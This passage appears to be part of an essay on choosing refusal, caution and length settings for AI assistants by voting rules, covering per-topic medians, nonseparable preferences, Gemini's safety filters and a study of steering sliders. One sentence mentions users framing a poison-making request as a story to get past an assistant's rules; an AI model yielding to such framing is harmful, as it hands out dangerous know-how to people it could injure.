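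A serious valley on a uniform-level setting also requires that the ideals be far apart compared with the deviation the person tolerates, that both topics make up a good share of what she asks, and that little of her use fall in between. A nurse who uses an assistant only for drug doses and crime novels might qualify. Most people probably ask about a wider range of things, which tends to fill the valley. But this is a guess about the typical user, because none of the studies of length and hedging discussed in earlier sections measured how quickly one person's losses grow on each topic.

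Two peaks are more plausible for refusals, because the condition for a single peak concerns the order in which the assistant starts allowing requests, and that order is unlikely to match everyone's. Survey answers suggest that people do not all rank content the same way, and a filter that ignores severity will allow some serious requests before mild ones. On a dial with only a few steps, each step allows many more requests at once, and a user whose order roughly agrees with the assistant's may well have a single peak. The most likely exceptions are users who strongly object to one kind of low-scoring content or strongly need one kind of high-scoring content.

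Researchers could check this condition more easily than the one for uniform-level settings. They could show a person requests from the lowest to the highest of the assistant's risk scores and ask whether the assistant should answer each one. If her answers go from yes to no and never back, she has a single peak on any setting that uses those scores, however strongly she feels about each request. For length or caution, whether she has a single peak depends on how much she gains and loses on each topic, so researchers would also have to measure how strong her preferences are.

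## Do separate settings for each topic solve the problem?

Separate settings solve most of the problem for one person who is willing to set them. But when a group shares an assistant, choosing the level for each topic separately can leave everyone worse off than one global setting would.

The woman from the previous section has an ideal caution level of 2 for fiction and 8 for medicine. With one setting for both, her best choice was 5, at an average loss of 9. Separate settings let her choose 2 and 8 and lose nothing. Whether her losses level off no longer matters, because each topic's curve has a single peak.

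Splitting a threshold setting by topic helps in the same way. The woman who wanted all her fiction requests answered and all her medical ones refused had three valleys on a single setting, and her highest total was 6. If each topic has its own setting, her value rises all the way on one and falls all the way on the other, and she gets 10. A valley can remain if the assistant ranks requests badly within a topic, but how it ranks a story against a question about drugs no longer affects her.

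### Taking the median topic by topic

Suppose three colleagues share an assistant and use it equally for fiction and medicine. The first colleague's ideal levels are 2 for fiction and 8 for medicine, the second's are 3 and 7, and the third's are 1 and 9. With a single global setting and squared losses, all three want level 5, and their average losses are 9, 4 and 16. If they instead apply the median rule to each topic, the levels are 2 for fiction and 8 for medicine, and their average losses fall to 0, 1 and 1.

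Nobody gains by misreporting here either, as long as each person prefers any combination of settings that lies between her ideal and another combination on every topic to that other combination. On each topic, a false report either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from her ideal. The honest result therefore lies between her ideal and the dishonest result on every topic, so she prefers it.

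Border and Jordan's *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (a 1981 working paper, published in a journal in 1983) shows that a rule must choose each setting separately to meet two requirements: nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, and if everyone has the same ideal combination of levels, the rule selects it. The rule must choose each level from people's ideal levels on that setting alone, using a one-dimensional rule that meets the same two requirements. Any rule built this way also meets both. The result assumes that each person has one ideal combination, that moving straight towards it is always an improvement, and that a person's preference between two levels of one setting never depends on the levels of the others. It also assumes that the scales have no ends.

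The rule can differ by topic. The colleagues could use the ordinary median for fiction and the more cautious version, with its extra fixed ballots, for medicine.

Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* from a weaker assumption, the preference for in-between combinations used above. This assumption means that a person has a single peak on each setting, at a level that doesn't depend on the other settings. A woman who always wants fiction at 2 satisfies it even if her choice between 0 and 5 for fiction changes with the level for medicine. Under this assumption, any rule that can produce every combination of levels and that nobody can manipulate must again be a version of the median applied to each setting.

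### When one setting depends on another

Preferences are separable if the level a person wants on one setting does not depend on the levels of the others. This is plausible for a fiction setting and a medicine setting, but less plausible for refusal and warning settings on the same topic. Some PRISM participants wanted to be able to override a refusal after a warning, which suggests that they would accept a warning in place of a refusal.

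Suppose a woman's ideal is refusal strictness 6 and warning level 2, and that every two extra steps of warnings lower the strictness she wants by one. With r for strictness and w for warnings, her loss could be

(r − 6)² + (r − 6)(w − 2) + (w − 2)².

Her two colleagues both report 6 for warnings, so the median is 6 whatever she reports. For strictness, they report 3 and 7. If she reports her true ideal of 6, she gets it, but with so many warnings she would rather have 4. Reporting 4 lowers her loss from 16 to 12. She therefore gains by misreporting, even though her preferences have a single peak on each scale.

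Border and Jordan prove that if people's losses may contain such a middle term, however small, the only rules that meet their two requirements are dictatorships, in which one person's ideal combination is always chosen.

In practice, a small dependence does little harm. If the middle term were a fifth as large, the woman would want strictness 5.6 instead of 6, and lying would lower her loss only from 16 to 15.84. A better choice of scales can also help. Her loss equals

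¾(r + w − 8)² + ¼(r − w − 4)²,

so her preferences are separable if one setting controls the total amount of caution and another the balance between refusals and warnings. If everyone's losses had this form, the group could take medians on those two scales, provided the results stayed within the range of the original ones. People who trade off refusals against warnings differently would need different scales, and Border and Jordan leave open how much disagreement of this kind it takes to rule out everything but dictatorship.

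Political surveys show that people's preferences are often not separable. Wikisum's *Lacy*, a set of student notes on the political scientist Dean Lacy's work, gives the example of a voter whose choice of party for Congress depends on which party holds the presidency. *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (Lacy, 2001) models how people with nonseparable preferences answer questions about one issue at a time. According to the related paper *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001), their answers should change with the order of the questions. In two survey experiments, nonseparable preferences explained the effects of question order, while political knowledge, party and ideology did not.

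When people answer a question about refusals, the number of warnings they assume may likewise depend on whether they have already answered the question about warnings. An operator could test for this by asking half the staff about refusals first and the other half about warnings first. If the median strictness differs between the halves by more than chance, the two settings probably should not be chosen separately.

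### When separate medians are worse for everyone

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each want full strictness, level 1, on one topic and none on the other two. Ann cares about medicine, Ben about weapons and Cara about hate speech. On every topic the reports are 1, 0 and 0, so the median is 0, and the assistant is lenient about everything. If their losses depend on the straight-line distance from their ideals, each is at a distance of 1. At a level of one third on each topic, all three would be closer, at

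√((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.82.

With a single global setting, all three people would have reported one third and got it, because each of them likes that level best when every topic must have the same one.

Border and Jordan note that rules nobody can manipulate do not always avoid such outcomes when there is more than one scale. But with two topics and an odd number of people, separate medians do avoid them if preferences are separable and single-peaked. Suppose someone proposes a stricter level on both topics. Fewer than half of the people want more strictness on the first topic, and fewer than half want it on the second, so at least one person wants it on neither and would be worse off. The same argument works for any other change. With three topics, three different minorities can together include everybody, as they do here.

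The comparison also depends on how each person's loss is calculated. If it is the sum of her distances on the three topics, the medians are better, because they give everyone a loss of 1 and the compromise gives everyone 4/3. But if each person cares three times as much about her own topic as about either of the others, the medians give everyone a loss of 3, while full strictness on all three topics gives everyone a loss of 2. The median rule picks the same settings in both cases because it ignores how much people care about each topic.

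Ann, Ben and Cara could agree to report one third on every topic, but then any two of them could gain by reporting their true ideals instead. If Ann and Ben did so, the medians would be one third for medicine and weapons and 0 for hate speech. Ann and Ben would each be 0.75 from their ideals, and Cara would be 1.11 from hers. *Single-Peakedness and Coalition-Proofness* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 1998) proves that median rules of this kind are coalition-proof, which means that any agreement to misreport that benefits a group also gives some of its members a reason to break it. This property is usually desirable in a voting rule, but here it prevents the three from escaping a result they all dislike.

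The medians can also violate an operator's requirements. Suppose the operator requires the three levels to add up to at least 1. Each person's ideal combination meets this requirement, but the medians add up to 0. *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) characterises the rules that nobody can manipulate when some combinations are unavailable. These rules are still generalised medians, but they must satisfy an extra condition. Some requirements cause no problem. For example, if everyone's report makes medicine at least as strict as fiction, the medians do too.

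### Requests that fit two topics

A novelist who asks how much of a heart drug would kill her villain is asking about both fiction and medicine. An assistant with a separate refusal setting for each topic has to decide which one applies. It could use the stricter one, but then a lenient setting for fiction doesn't help her whenever her plot depends on a drug.

Suppose 40% of her requests are ordinary fiction, 40% are ordinary medical questions and 20% are medical fiction, for which she also wants level 2. If the stricter setting applies when topics overlap, her best choice is 2 for fiction and 6 for medicine, a compromise between her real medical questions and her medical fiction. If we measure loss as the squared distance from the level she wants, her average loss is 4.8, compared with 8.6 under the best global setting. Separate settings therefore remove a little under half of the loss.

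Making medical fiction a third topic would fix this example, but there is always another distinction to draw. A user may want blunt answers about her own prescriptions but careful ones when her teenage son is using the assistant. Her ideal level can vary as much within a topic as between topics, and a setting for that topic then has the same problems as a global one.

The setting someone prefers for one topic can also depend on the setting for another, because some users try to get around the rules. If an assistant will explain how to make a poison whenever the request is framed as a story, a strict setting for chemistry prevents little harm. Someone who worries about this might want chemistry to be strict only if fiction is strict too. Her preferences would then not be separable even between topics.

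### What products offer

Google comes closest to offering separate strictness settings. Developers can set a filter threshold for each of five categories of harm, though the filters are off by default in Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google advises developers to change them only if an application consistently needs it, and suggests that a video game maker might allow more dangerous content in dialogue.

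According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, every Gemini model has built-in protections against severe harms, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and developers cannot switch these protections off. If a group set each of Google's adjustable settings to its members' median choice, it would therefore be choosing only how much protection to add to a fixed minimum.

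The categories are kinds of harm rather than topics, so they would not help the woman with ideals of 2 and 8. A story about a poisoning and a question about a lethal dose could both count as dangerous content. A developer can still treat them differently by changing the thresholds from one interaction to the next. But the developer then has to work out which requests are fiction, and the user has no control unless the application gives her some.

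ChatGPT's style controls, described in the first section, save a user effort because her choices carry over to new chats. But the same choices then apply whether the chat is about her novel or her prescriptions.

### What people did with sliders

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 people in the US and Canada try four chatbots. Participants first rated their own preferences on four scales, such as budget to luxury or touristy to hipster. They then chose a gift, planned a trip to Paris, found a restaurant and picked recipes, using a different chatbot for each task. Each task had one relevant scale.

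Three of the chatbots used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal representations to push its answers towards, say, luxury. One let people set the strength of the push with a slider from −100 to 100. Another showed people pairs of answers beforehand and used their choices to narrow down the strength. The third adjusted the strength during the conversation when the person sounded dissatisfied. The fourth chatbot had no steering, so people could only type what they wanted.

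| Chatbot | Strength on the same side as the stated preference | Average gap between the two | Correlation of replies with the stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 86% | 28 | 0.46 |
| Pairs of answers | 86% | 41 | 0.59 |
| Learning from conversation | 57% | 50 | 0.14 |
| Typing only | – | – | 0.03 |

The slider and the pairs of answers brought replies closer to what people had said they wanted. The correlations look more certain than they are, because Bo and colleagues treated each message as a separate observation even though each person received several. Even with the slider, two of the 14 people chose the side opposite to the preference they had stated shortly before. Many participants said their preferences had changed during the task.

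One person shopping for jewellery moved the slider across its whole range in a single conversation, and the chatbot recommended Tiffany & Co. for a ring and the budget chain Claire's for earrings. The person may just have been curious about the slider, but if not, even "gifts" was too broad a topic for one setting.

The method with pairs of answers can fail even when a person's preferences have a single peak. It starts by comparing −100 with 100, and if the person prefers 100, even slightly, it raises the lower strength to 0. Someone whose ideal is −30 might slightly prefer 100 to −100 because she minds extravagance less than extreme thrift. The rest of the search would then exclude her ideal. One participant ended up at −75, well towards budget, but then kept asking for diamond studs and designer brands. Bo and colleagues suspect that two or three rounds were too few.

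Although the slider gave better-matched replies, people rated it about the same as typing. Only the chatbot that showed pairs of answers scored significantly higher than typing on satisfaction. When asked which chatbot they would use again, six people rated the slider highest of the three steered chatbots, five chose the one that learned, and three chose the one that showed pairs of answers. Each person's favourite scored well above typing, but the best of three ratings would tend to beat a fourth even if people rated at random.

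People also disagreed about which method was less work. One said typing out what he wanted took "too much effort", while another preferred to "dump my thoughts" and let the model sort them out. A third said being given pairs of answers felt like "doubling my effort" for no immediate benefit. Each task involved only one scale, and none of the scales was for length, hedging or strictness. An assistant with those three settings for each of ten topics would have thirty controls.

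### Asking less and guessing more

An assistant could ask about a few topics and guess the rest. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, model this trade-off. A user has n yes-or-no preferences, the assistant asks about k of them, and it guesses B of the others wrongly. Her utility is

U = n − k − B,

so answering a question costs her as much as one correct guess is worth. Users come in two opposite types, and each preference departs from the user's type with some probability.

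Suppose there are ten topics, half of all users lean strict and half lean lenient, and each user goes against her leaning on 10% of topics on average. Without asking, the assistant gets five topics right on average. After asking about one topic, it can guess her preference on each of the other nine with 82% accuracy. If her utility is the number of topics the assistant gets right minus the number of questions it asks, the first question raises her expected utility from 5 to 7.4. A second would lower it to 6.6, because the gain in accuracy is too small to make up for the burden of another question.

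If 90% of users lean lenient, it is better on average not to ask, because expected utility is 8.2 without a question and 7.4 with one. But without a question, the assistant gets only one topic in ten right for users who lean strict. Park and colleagues are concerned about such users, since guesses based on the whole population favour the majority.

The model overestimates how well an assistant can guess people's wishes if their wishes on different topics are only loosely related. If those wishes were unrelated and evenly split, each question would inform the assistant about only one topic and would never be worth asking. In PRISM, personal information barely improved predictions of which replies people would prefer, which gives some reason to doubt that an assistant could guess well.

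Another way to save effort is to show only the controls that matter for the current request. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that samples several drafts for a prompt, finds the main ways they differ and turns those into labelled sliders. The user doesn't have to set anything in advance or name the quality she wants to change, but she has to make the adjustments again for each new prompt.
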